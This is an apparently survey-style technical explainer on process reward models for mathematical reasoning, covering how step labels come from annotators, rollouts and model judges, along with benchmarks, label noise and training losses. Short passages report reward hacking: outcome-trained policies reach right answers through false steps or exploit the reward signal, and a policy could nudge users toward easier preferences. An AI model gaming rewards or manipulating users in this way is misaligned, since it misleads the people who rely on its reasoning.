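# Process reward models trained on correct/incorrect step labels, and what they miss

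## What a process reward model is and how it is used and tested

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's solution. It is a type of reward model, a network that assigns a number to a language model's output so that developers can pick the best of several outputs or train the language model to produce better ones. Most work on process reward models concerns mathematics, where a solution runs over many lines and an error in one line can invalidate the lines that follow.

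*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) includes a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. A language model calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, turns this into 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands to 5x = 6x − 14, and gets 14. Each line of the solution is a step. A prefix is the problem plus the steps written so far, and a trajectory is the problem plus all the steps of one solution.

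The policy is the language model that writes the solutions. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Here an action is a step, and the prefix is the situation in which the policy takes it. A rollout is a completion sampled from a prefix to see whether it reaches the right answer. Sampling is random, so twenty rollouts from one prefix may end in several different answers.

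A process reward model (PRM) scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether the final answer was right. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), developers usually train a PRM by fine-tuning a language model on a binary label for each step, using cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a category. The resulting model is a step classifier whose score is the probability that a step is correct.

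In practice the two types are harder to tell apart, because many ORMs also score partial solutions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an ORM that makes a prediction at every token (a word or fragment of a word), with the correctness of the final answer as the label for every token. Midway through a solution, its score predicts the outcome, while a step classifier's score rates the work already done. Lambert notes that step labels do not necessarily show whether the policy is on the right path, only whether the step is correct.

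### Two early results that seemed to disagree

The comparison between the two kinds of feedback goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, November 2022), which tested both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. The paper measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step according to human annotators.

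The kind of feedback made little difference to final-answer accuracy. With a majority vote over 96 samples, a policy trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% of problems wrong, and one trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% wrong. Using a reward model instead to choose among the imitation-trained policy's samples lowered the error to 14.8% with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM.

The policies differed more in their reasoning. Trace error was 19.8% for the answer-trained policy and 11.4% for the imitator. One of the answer-trained policy's solutions reached the correct number of face masks by claiming that "there are 2 days in a day". Choosing among samples with an ORM lowered trace error to 12.4% for the answer-trained policy and 4.4% for the imitator, which left the gap about as wide. Choosing with the PRM brought the imitator to 3.5%, but the annotators disagreed enough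 that the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is weak evidence that the PRM was better. Much of the gap between the policies closed only when the training changed. A policy trained to earn a high score from the ORM, rather than just to get answers right, had a trace error of 5.5%.

Although the ORM's labels never covered reasoning, Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspected this was because recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally, but they warned that the effect might be specific to this kind of problem. Their PRM started from the ORM's parameters and trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions, so the experiment could not show how a PRM would perform with many more step labels.

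Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, ran that experiment in May 2023. They moved to MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and fine-tuned their reward models from GPT-4. They paid for about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as PRM800K. For each of 500 test problems, they sampled 1,860 solutions and kept the one the PRM scored highest, which was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead widened as the number grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples per question, the PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8% and the majority's 61.3%.

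Those two large reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference between them can't be attributed to the labels alone. The team therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained three series of small reward models on identical solutions. The first used step labels from the large PRM, the second used whole-solution labels from the same PRM, and the third used labels from a simple check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The second series matters most because its labels also came from the large PRM, so the advantage of step labels can't be due merely to the PRM's labels being more accurate than those from the final-answer check.

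Lightman and colleagues explain the result in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which part of a solution caused it to fail. Most sampled solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so the label "wrong" adds little information, and an ORM has to learn from many such labels where solutions tend to fail. Step labels give the location of the error and the number of correct steps before it. Lightman and colleagues also think their results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had roughly compared a little process feedback with a lot of outcome feedback. In Lightman and colleagues' own scaling curves, the two perform about equally well.

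Their other argument is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Feedback on steps rewards reasoning that humans endorse, whereas feedback on outcomes rewards whatever produces the outcome, and in the worst case a policy learns to exploit the reward signal. Safety methods often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. Since process feedback had improved performance, Lightman and colleagues called its tax negative and hoped that this would speed its adoption. Uesato and colleagues had made the related argument that if users rate an assistant's individual actions, training doesn't reward the assistant for nudging those users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

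The experiments support a weaker claim than this. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to train a policy against their PRM, so they did not observe what a policy does when step scores are its reward. They also left open whether the result holds outside mathematics. Uesato and colleagues pointed out that a written chain of reasoning need not match the computation inside the network.

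Both results are now dated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500, the set of 500 problems behind the 78.2% figure, among the tests that the strongest models have nearly exhausted, and finds that scores on it are no longer reported for frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Outcome feedback has also had more success in recent years. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Gan, Zhou and colleagues, who are proponents of PRMs, credit RL on checkable final answers with driving substantial progress in reasoning models. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, RL from outcomes needs no more data than RL from process feedback, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Those factors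 can still be large in practice, but the theorem undercuts the idea that outcome feedback is hopeless in principle for long solutions.

### Three uses

The simplest use is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N complete solutions and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. An ORM can also be used this way, since the solutions are complete before they are scored. Using a PRM requires combining its step scores into one number for each solution; Lightman and colleagues multiplied them.

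Beam search, as described in *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), uses the PRM's scores while a solution is still being generated. The search keeps a fixed number of prefixes, say four. From each prefix, the policy samples several next steps, say four, which makes sixteen longer prefixes. The PRM scores all sixteen, the search keeps the best four, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A variant in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) splits the search into separate subtrees so that the surviving solutions do not all resemble one another.

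Beam search needs a more reliable PRM than best-of-N does, because a low score on a promising early step removes every solution that would have followed from it. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after each step gave a final-answer error 1 to 2 percentage points higher than choosing among finished solutions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) later compared beam search with best-of-N at several levels of difficulty and found that which one works better depends on the problem. With small sampling budgets, picking the best search strategy for each level nearly outperformed best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation.

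PRMs are also used as a reward in RL, where their scores change the policy itself. In a simple version by Uesato and colleagues, the policy proposed 96 candidates for each step, the PRM picked one to continue from, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the resulting solutions. More recent methods include the step scores directly in the reward. Gan and colleagues explain the benefit using a common type of RL that samples a group of solutions to one problem and compares each solution's reward with those of the rest. If every solution fails, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Step scores could still distinguish a solution that went wrong on the last line from one that went wrong on the first.

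### Value, Q-value and advantage

Correctness is only one thing that a step score could measure. RL supplies another, the chance of eventual success. The value of a prefix $s$ under a policy $\pi$, written $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the probability that $\pi$ reaches the right answer from $s$. The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same probability just after the step $a$ has joined the prefix. The advantage, which Setlur and colleagues also call progress, is the difference:

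$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference with two steps, one that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and one that raises it by 0.20. Suppose the first step starts from a prefix with value 0.60 and the second from a prefix with value 0.30. Their Q-values are then 0.55 and 0.50. A beam search that ranks by Q-value and keeps only one prefix would choose the first step, even though it lowered the chance of success, because it started from a higher-value prefix. Ranking by advantage would choose the second step.

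Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate them from rollouts. If 11 of 20 rollouts from a prefix reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.55. Some papers put the Q-value on a different scale. For example, *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) uses its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, which turns 0.50 into 0 and 0.55 into about 0.2. Steps rank in the same order on either scale.

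All three quantities depend on the policy that finishes the solution, whereas a step's correctness does not. Setlur and colleagues consider a step that merely restates the question. A very capable policy succeeds equally often before and after this step, so the step's advantage is zero. A step classifier should still score it highly because it contains no error.

### Two kinds of test

The older test of a PRM is best-of-N accuracy. The tester samples N solutions to each problem, selects the one the PRM scores highest, checks its final answer against the key, and reports the share of problems answered correctly. The test measures a result developers care about, and it is easy to run on any problems with an answer key.

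Best-of-N accuracy is only a rough measure of step scoring, though. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProcessBench* that it depends heavily on the policy that wrote the solutions and does not show how well the PRM assesses individual steps. They also had experts check solutions that ended in the right answer. The experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 18.8% of those for MATH, rising to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which are harder. On hard problems, best-of-N accuracy therefore gives full credit for choosing many solutions that contain a faulty step.

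ProcessBench tests the step scores directly. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from those four collections, written by twelve different language models. For each solution, the PRM has to locate the first error or report that there is none. In one example, the problem is to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the PRM should identify that step as the first error. The benchmark doesn't test steps after the first error, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false premise counts as correct.

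Three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. The remaining labels are probably good, but the test is skewed towards errors that people can agree on.

For a step classifier, the location of the first error is simply the first step that it labels incorrect. Some PRMs output a score with no natural cut-off, and for these Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K portion. They then compute two accuracies: $a$, the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds exactly the right step, and $b$, the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The headline figure, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

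$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of a PRM's accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, stays close to the lower of the two. A PRM that approved every step would score 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on flawless ones, for an F1 of zero. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Math-Shepherd, an early PRM whose labels came from rollouts. On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd passes 91.7% of the flawless solutions but finds the error in only 32.4% of the flawed ones, which gives it an F1 of 47.9, compared with an ordinary average of 62.

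In the original 2024 evaluation, Math-Shepherd averaged 31.5 over the four collections, and a step classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with no special training for the task, averaged 87.9 when the team prompted it to look for the error. By November 2026, the best PRMs in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues scored between 74 and 76. These models write out an analysis before they judge a step. The plain step classifier is now an old design, but it is still the baseline for newer PRMs.

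A common objection, made by Li and Li, is that classification treats each prefix independently and ignores the relative importance of the steps. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that every prediction draws on the whole prefix, but object that the training objective imposes no relation between one score and the next. If these objections are right, a correct-or-incorrect label for each step can miss how the steps depend on each other and how much each one matters to the solution.

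## How steps get their correct or incorrect labels

A step classifier learns the definition of "correct" used to label its training steps, and that definition varies with the source of the labels. Human annotators judge whether a step is sound. Rollouts test whether some language model can still reach the right answer after the step. A second language model can also judge the step, and in logic problems a symbolic prover can check whether it follows from the earlier ones. Researchers turned to these automated methods mainly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect.

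### Human annotators

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to write each step on a new line, which made solutions easy to split into steps. Annotators then marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method.

The paper describes neutral steps in two ways. In the main text, they are ambiguous steps, either subtly misleading or technically valid but poor suggestions. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate, correct and easy to verify, but it doesn't make the progress towards the solution that a positive step must make. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict all three labels and decided only at scoring time whether neutral counted as correct. A purely binary scheme has to make that decision earlier,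 and so loses any information about progress that the neutral labels contained.

The team collected the labels in two phases. In the first, which produced about 40,000 labels, annotators graded several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all of them were wrong. Solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. In the second phase, annotators graded complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no label.

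The second phase ran in ten rounds, and the team retrained its PRM between rounds on all the labels collected so far. Annotators received the solutions that the current PRM rated highest even though their final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas a random wrong solution often contains an obvious error that the PRM would learn little from. As a result, only 13.2% of second-phase solutions end in the right answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. Still, 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct, because each solution contributes all the steps before its first error.

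Lightman and colleagues could not afford to test this strategy with human annotators, so they tested it on small models and used the large PRM to label the steps. Choosing convincing wrong answers was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. They also tried retraining the model that chose the solutions, as they had done when collecting the human labels, but this gave no further improvement and was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose.

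The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The commonly cited figures of 800,000 labels and 75,000 solutions exclude quality-control items and steps that annotators could not finish. To join the second phase, an annotator had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The team then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and dropped annotators whose performance declined. The 75% threshold was an entry requirement for individual annotators and does not measure the dataset's accuracy.

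### Rollouts in place of annotators

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. This idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a move in a game by playing out what could follow it.

They began by sampling 15 solutions to each training problem from each of several language models and deleting the duplicates. They then cut each solution off after its first step and had another model, the completer, write eight endings. A script can compare the final answers of those endings with the answer key. The team repeated this after the second step, the third, and so on to the end of the solution. If $k$ of the $N$ endings are right, the two possible labels are

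$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \geq 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

In Wang and colleagues' dataset, a step is "correct" if the completer, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model called LLemma, reached the right answer from it at least once in eight attempts. A correct step has a hard label of 1, while its soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeeded, so a step with three successes has a soft label of 0.375. Wang and colleagues trained on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because a language model can learn to output one of two special tokens without any change to its architecture. The procedure gave them about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH.

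Wang and colleagues checked the method by labelling 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four rollouts per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. With more rollouts, the hard labels matched less often, which the researchers attributed to false positives, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. PRMs trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well. Label quality dropped markedly when the completer had not seen the problems in training, so the 86% is probably partly due to the completer having seen them.

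Running eight completions after every step takes a lot of compute. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OmegaPRM that reduces this compute with a divide-and-conquer search for the first error. The resulting labels still depend on whether the completer succeeds.

### How often rollouts mislabel a step

The error rates follow from a short formula. Let $r$ be the probability that one rollout from a given step reaches the right answer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, write the chance that the step receives a hard label of 1 as

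$$P(\text{label} = 1) = 1 - (1 - r)^N$$

Consider a wrong step from which the completer recovers 20% of the time. With eight rollouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.8^8$, or about 83%, so the wrong step will usually count as correct. Now consider a right step in a hard problem that the completer finishes only 10% of the time. All eight rollouts fail with probability $0.9^8$, about 43%, and the right step then counts as wrong. Changing the number of rollouts exchanges one kind of mistake for the other:

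| Rollouts per step | Wrong step (r = 0.2) gets the label "correct" | Right step (r = 0.1) gets the label "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |

The middle column fits the drop in agreement that Wang and colleagues saw when they added rollouts. A stricter rule that requires at least two successes out of eight has the opposite effect. The wrong step then passes only 50% of the time, but the right step fails 81% of the time.

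No cut-off can label both steps correctly, because the wrong step has the higher success rate. Unlimited rollouts would give the exact rates, 0.2 and 0.1, but the two steps would still be in the wrong order. Rollout labels therefore have two separate problems. One is sampling noise, which shrinks as rollouts are added. The other is that a completer can succeed after a wrong step or fail after a sound one, and adding rollouts doesn't fix this.

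*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of a false positive and a false negative from a PRM trained on rollout labels. The PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime while finding the prime factors of 10,101, although 481 is 13 × 37. It gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. Xie and colleagues trace false positives to completers that correct an earlier error, and false negatives to completers that make an error after a correct step. A stronger completer should therefore produce fewer false negatives but may well produce more false positives.

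They also compared hard rollout labels with human labels on part of the PRM800K test set, using seven different completers. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Size did not help much. A 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model reached 63.1%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 66.5%.

These figures are far below the 86% in Wang and colleagues' check, and the difference in material probably explains much of the gap. GSM8K problems are easy, and the completer in that check had been trained on them. PRM800K problems are harder, and most of the solutions were picked because a PRM had scored them highly despite their errors. The lower figures are likely the better guide for competition mathematics, though this selection may make them somewhat too low.

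### Model judges and symbolic provers

A language model can judge each step directly, so the label doesn't depend on whether the solution reaches the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from their own team at Alibaba, check every step of 860,000 solutions. This method labels a step correct if the model finds nothing wrong with it, so any error the model misses is labeled correct in the training data. When the team tested the same model on ProcessBench, it located 62.8% of the errors in flawed GSM8K solutions but only 36.6% of those in the much harder Omni-MATH solutions.

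For some kinds of reasoning, a computer can check whether each step is correct. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) generate logical arguments from rule templates and confirm every step with a symbolic prover. They then corrupt one step, treat its false conclusion as true, and recompute all the later steps. If the prover can still derive the corrupted conclusion from the earlier steps, they discard the example. Structural errors, such as applying a rule backwards, need a different check because the conclusion may happen to be true. Finally, they translate the sound and corrupted arguments into English. A step is labeled correct if it can be derived from what came before, and the position of the first error is known because the researchers inserted it.

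These labels are close to exact, but they cover a narrow range of mistakes because the templates limit which errors can occur. The prover also verifies only the symbolic argument, not its English translation. A PRM trained on these labels and used to choose among eight solutions on seven logic benchmarks raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 52.8% to 59.1%, compared with 57.5% for the best rival. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the lead over the best rival was only half a point. The training transferred weakly to mathematics. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 without it to 19.2 with 20,000 examples, which is still very low.

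Chi and Wang also used 100 of these arguments to test general models as judges. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the arguments. The figures for GPT-5 were 86.6% and 57.5%. A judge that classifies most steps correctly can still put the first error in the wrong place, because misjudging one early step is enough to do that.

### What happens when only the label source changes

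Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of four sets of labels and tested the resulting classifiers on ProcessBench. The two middle columns show each classifier's results on Omni-MATH, the hardest of its four collections.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Omni-MATH errors located | Flawless Omni-MATH solutions passed | Average F1, all collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
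| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same solutions and differ only in the labels. Switching from rollouts to a judge added 6.4 points. The human labels did best with the least data, and they did so on Omni-MATH even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. That result is harder to interpret because PRM800K's solutions came from a different policy and were chosen to be deceptive, and because ProcessBench's annotators judged correctness much as PRM800K's did. Some of the advantage may come from the solutions or from the similarity between PRM800K's labels and the test's.

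On Omni-MATH, the classifier trained on the team's own rollouts rejected almost half of the flawless solutions, which fits the arithmetic above if many correct steps in hard problems had led to eight failures. On GSM8K, where a completer rarely fails, the same classifier had the highest F1 of the four, at 74.0 against 68.2 for the one trained on human labels. Rollout labels seem to work well on problems the completer can nearly always solve, but those are also the problems where a PRM is least needed.

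Rollout labels look better when the task is to pick a right answer than when it is to find an error. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on their rollout labels beat one trained on PRM800K at choosing among MATH solutions written by LLaMA2-70B. They credited their dataset, which was four times the size and more closely matched the models that wrote the solutions. When Zhang and colleagues used their four classifiers to choose among eight solutions, the one trained on their own rollout labels also scored highest, at 65.9% against 64.9% for the one trained on human labels, though a simple majority vote got 66.2%.

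Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between judging a step and predicting success. They think a PRM should judge the current step regardless of what follows. Rollouts instead estimate how likely a step is to lead to a correct answer, so training on them makes a PRM more like a predictor of success. Xie and colleagues agree about what a PRM should do.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does not share that aim. It defines the quality of a prefix as its chance of success. By that standard, the wrong step with a 20% success rate deserves a higher score than the right step with 10%, and the only fault in a soft label is sampling noise. Much of what critics call label noise is therefore a disagreement about what a PRM should measure. The criticism is still fair when developers present the score as the probability that a step is correct.

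### Consensus filtering, and hard against soft labels

Zhang and colleagues then combined their two automatic sources of labels. They kept a solution only if the judge labels and the rollout labels put the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A classifier trained on these solutions was much better at locating errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge labels.

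The filter matched the judge with less than half the training data, but did not clearly beat it. It also doesn't reduce the labelling work, since both methods have to run on every solution before the filter can compare them. It may favour clear-cut cases, because the solutions on which the judge and the rollouts disagree probably include many difficult ones. The team still used this filter for the PRMs it released.

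In a larger experiment with 3 million samples and eight rollouts per step, hard and soft labels performed about the same before filtering. After the filter reduced the data to 1.5 million samples, hard labels were substantially better for both locating errors and choosing among solutions.

Suppose a correct step in a hard problem leads to the right answer in three of eight rollouts, so its hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.375. Before filtering, many wrong steps also have a hard label of 1, and Zhang and colleagues think this noise hid the difference between training on hard and soft labels. The filter removes many of those wrong steps because the judge must also accept each step, so most of the remaining 1s are correct. The correct step's soft label stays at 0.375 even though the rollouts and the judge both accept it. A classifier trained on soft labels therefore learns to give correct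 steps low scores when the problem is hard, which makes them harder to distinguish from wrong steps.

Soft labels are also imprecise. If the true success rate is 0.5, the fraction observed in eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.18. More rollouts would help, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that the gain would justify the extra compute. They also used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and squared error for soft labels, so the choice of loss may account for part of the difference in results.

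In their study of data efficiency, Li and colleagues found that hard labels did better than soft labels without any filter. They used a public dataset of problems that include images, with 16 rollouts per step, and tested their PRMs against human step labels. Hard labels scored 65.1 and soft labels 61.5 with one base model, and 65.6 and 62.2 with another. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues found a substantial difference between the two kinds of label without a filter, so the evidence is mixed.

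Zhang's and Li's teams both tried requiring more than one successful rollout to label a step correct. For Zhang and colleagues, performance declined as the threshold rose above one success in eight. For Li and colleagues, who used 16 rollouts, the score fell from 65.1 to 64.3 when a step needed two successes and to 63.0 when it needed three. Requiring only one success labels many incorrect steps as correct, but labeling correct steps as incorrect appears to do more damage.

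### Training with labels that are known to be noisy

Training can try to allow for label noise that can't be avoided. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an extreme example. It discards Math-Shepherd's step labels and marks every step in a solution correct if the final answer is right and wrong if it is not, which mislabels all the sound steps in a failed solution. To compensate, the classifier divides its probability among right, wrong and a "buffer" for doubtful cases. Probability in the buffer can count towards whichever label the step has, so the classifier is penalized less for disagreeing with a label that seems wrong. Training includes the buffer only at random, because otherwise the classifier could put all its probability there and learn nothing.

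FreePRM averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. Most of the gain seems to have come from giving extra weight to the last step, a simpler change than adding the random buffer. In a test with a fifth of the data, the buffer raised the score from 28.5 to 34.3, while the extra weight, without a buffer, raised it to 49.1. The last step's label is the most reliable under this scheme because that step is closest to the final answer. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, since the score varied erratically with the amount of data, from 49.1 on 20% to 41.7 on 40% and 53.0 on all of it. Even so, the result suggests that Math-Shepherd's low score is partly due to how the classifier was trained, as well as to its labels.

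Xie and colleagues repaired the labels in two stages. In the first, a language model checked whether each successful rollout reached the correct answer by explicitly correcting the step under test. If it did, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. This stage targeted false positives and raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the completer and the judge. In the second stage, they trained a PRM on the repaired labels, used it to score the training data, and replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a threshold. They ran this stage for three rounds, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

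With 128,000 solutions, the average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 on the raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second, about level with the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. The argument for the second stage is weaker than its result. Xie and colleagues reason that little noise remains after the first stage, so when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. But with the completer and judge used to make their training data, the repaired labels still disagreed with human ones about 31% of the time. A PRM that overwrites its own training labels could also entrench its mistakes, and the benchmark gains are the main reason to think this did not happen here.

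Another approach is to train on only some of the labelled solutions. Li and colleagues started from 565,000 solutions in which only 3.6% of the steps were labelled "wrong". They ranked solutions higher if they mixed correct and incorrect steps and if the steps marked correct had a high average success rate. The second criterion guards against steps that were marked correct because one or two of 16 rollouts happened to succeed. A model trained on the top-ranked tenth of the data scored 65.5, slightly above the 65.1 from training on the full dataset, while a random tenth gave 62.9. With a second base model, matching the full dataset took a quarter of the data.

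Selecting a quarter of the data on reliability alone gave a score of 62.8, below the 63.4 for a random quarter. Selecting on mixture alone gave 64.7. Solutions with the most reliable positive labels tend to contain no errors, so a classifier can't learn to recognise errors from them.

Li and colleagues' later paper deals with the uncertainty that a small number of rollouts leaves behind. Ordinary training on soft labels treats 4 successes out of 16 as if the true success rate were exactly 0.25. Their model, BetaPRM, instead outputs two numbers for each step: an estimated success rate $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is high when the model is confident in the estimate. Together these define a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, with parameters $\alpha = \mu\kappa$ and $\beta = (1-\mu)\kappa$. Training maximises the probability of the observed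 count $K$ out of $N$:

$$p(K \mid N, \alpha, \beta) = \binom{N}{K}\,\frac{B(K+\alpha,\; N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here $B$ is the Beta function, a normalising factor. The loss is large when a confident estimate is far from the observed count, and smaller when the estimate is unconfident, because an unconfident estimate spreads its probability over many possible counts. An extra term in the loss discourages high confidence when the estimate and the count disagree.

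When BetaPRM chose among 16 solutions and marked down those with many uncertain steps, it beat the ordinary soft-label PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the base model. Its confidence estimates also allowed sampling to stop early on some problems, which cut generated tokens by 17% to 34% with no loss of accuracy.

BetaPRM's ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed relative to soft labels, with scores moving by between −0.6 and +1.2 points across four base models. The group's earlier hard-label PRM had scored 65.1 on the same test, while BetaPRM scored 61.0 with the same base model. Modelling the count more carefully deals with sampling noise, but BetaPRM still learns to predict success, whereas the test's annotators judged whether each step was correct.

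## The classifier's loss, and in what sense it treats steps separately

Training turns step labels into scores in much the same way whatever their source. The objection that classification ignores how steps depend on each other is about this training. The objection is partly right, but the extent depends on details that papers often leave out, such as whether the labels stop at the first error.

### How the model produces a score

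A step classifier starts as an ordinary language model, which computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token it reads. Its final layer, the head, normally turns the hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually replace this head with one that outputs the probability that a step is correct, and use its output only at the end of each step.

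Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a special marker token after each step. A small two-layer network turns the hidden state at the marker into two numbers, $l_1$ for "correct" and $l_0$ for "incorrect". The softmax function then converts them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{l_1}}{e^{l_0}+e^{l_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = l_1 - l_0$$

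Only the difference $z$ matters. It is the step's logit, the log-odds that the step is correct.

Other teams keep the original head and use the probability of a vocabulary token as the score. Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 to predict the label as a single token after the last token of each step, and the ordinary soft-label PRM that Li and colleagues compared with BetaPRM uses the probability of "Yes" at a marker. In all these designs, one pass over the solution scores every step. During training, a mask limits the loss to the positions where the model scores a step. Lambert's example code does this by giving all other tokens the label −100.

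### The loss and its gradient

Let a solution have $H$ steps, with a label $c_i$ of 1 or 0 and a score $p_i$ for each. The binary cross-entropy loss, as Li and Li present it, is an average over the steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\Big[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

A hard label makes one of the two terms zero for each step. Before the division by $H$, a correct step with a score of 0.9 adds $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the loss, while an incorrect step with the same score adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$.

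The gradient shows how training changes each score. When the logit rises, $\log p_i$ rises at the rate $1-p_i$ and $\log(1-p_i)$ falls at the rate $p_i$. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{1}{H}\Big[c_i(1-p_i) - (1-c_i)\,p_i\Big] = \frac{p_i - c_i}{H}$$

Training moves each step's logit in the direction opposite to its gradient. In a ten-step solution, a correct step with a score of 0.9 has a gradient of −0.01, so its logit rises slightly. An incorrect step with the same score has a gradient of 0.09, so its logit falls nine times as fast as the correct step's logit rises.

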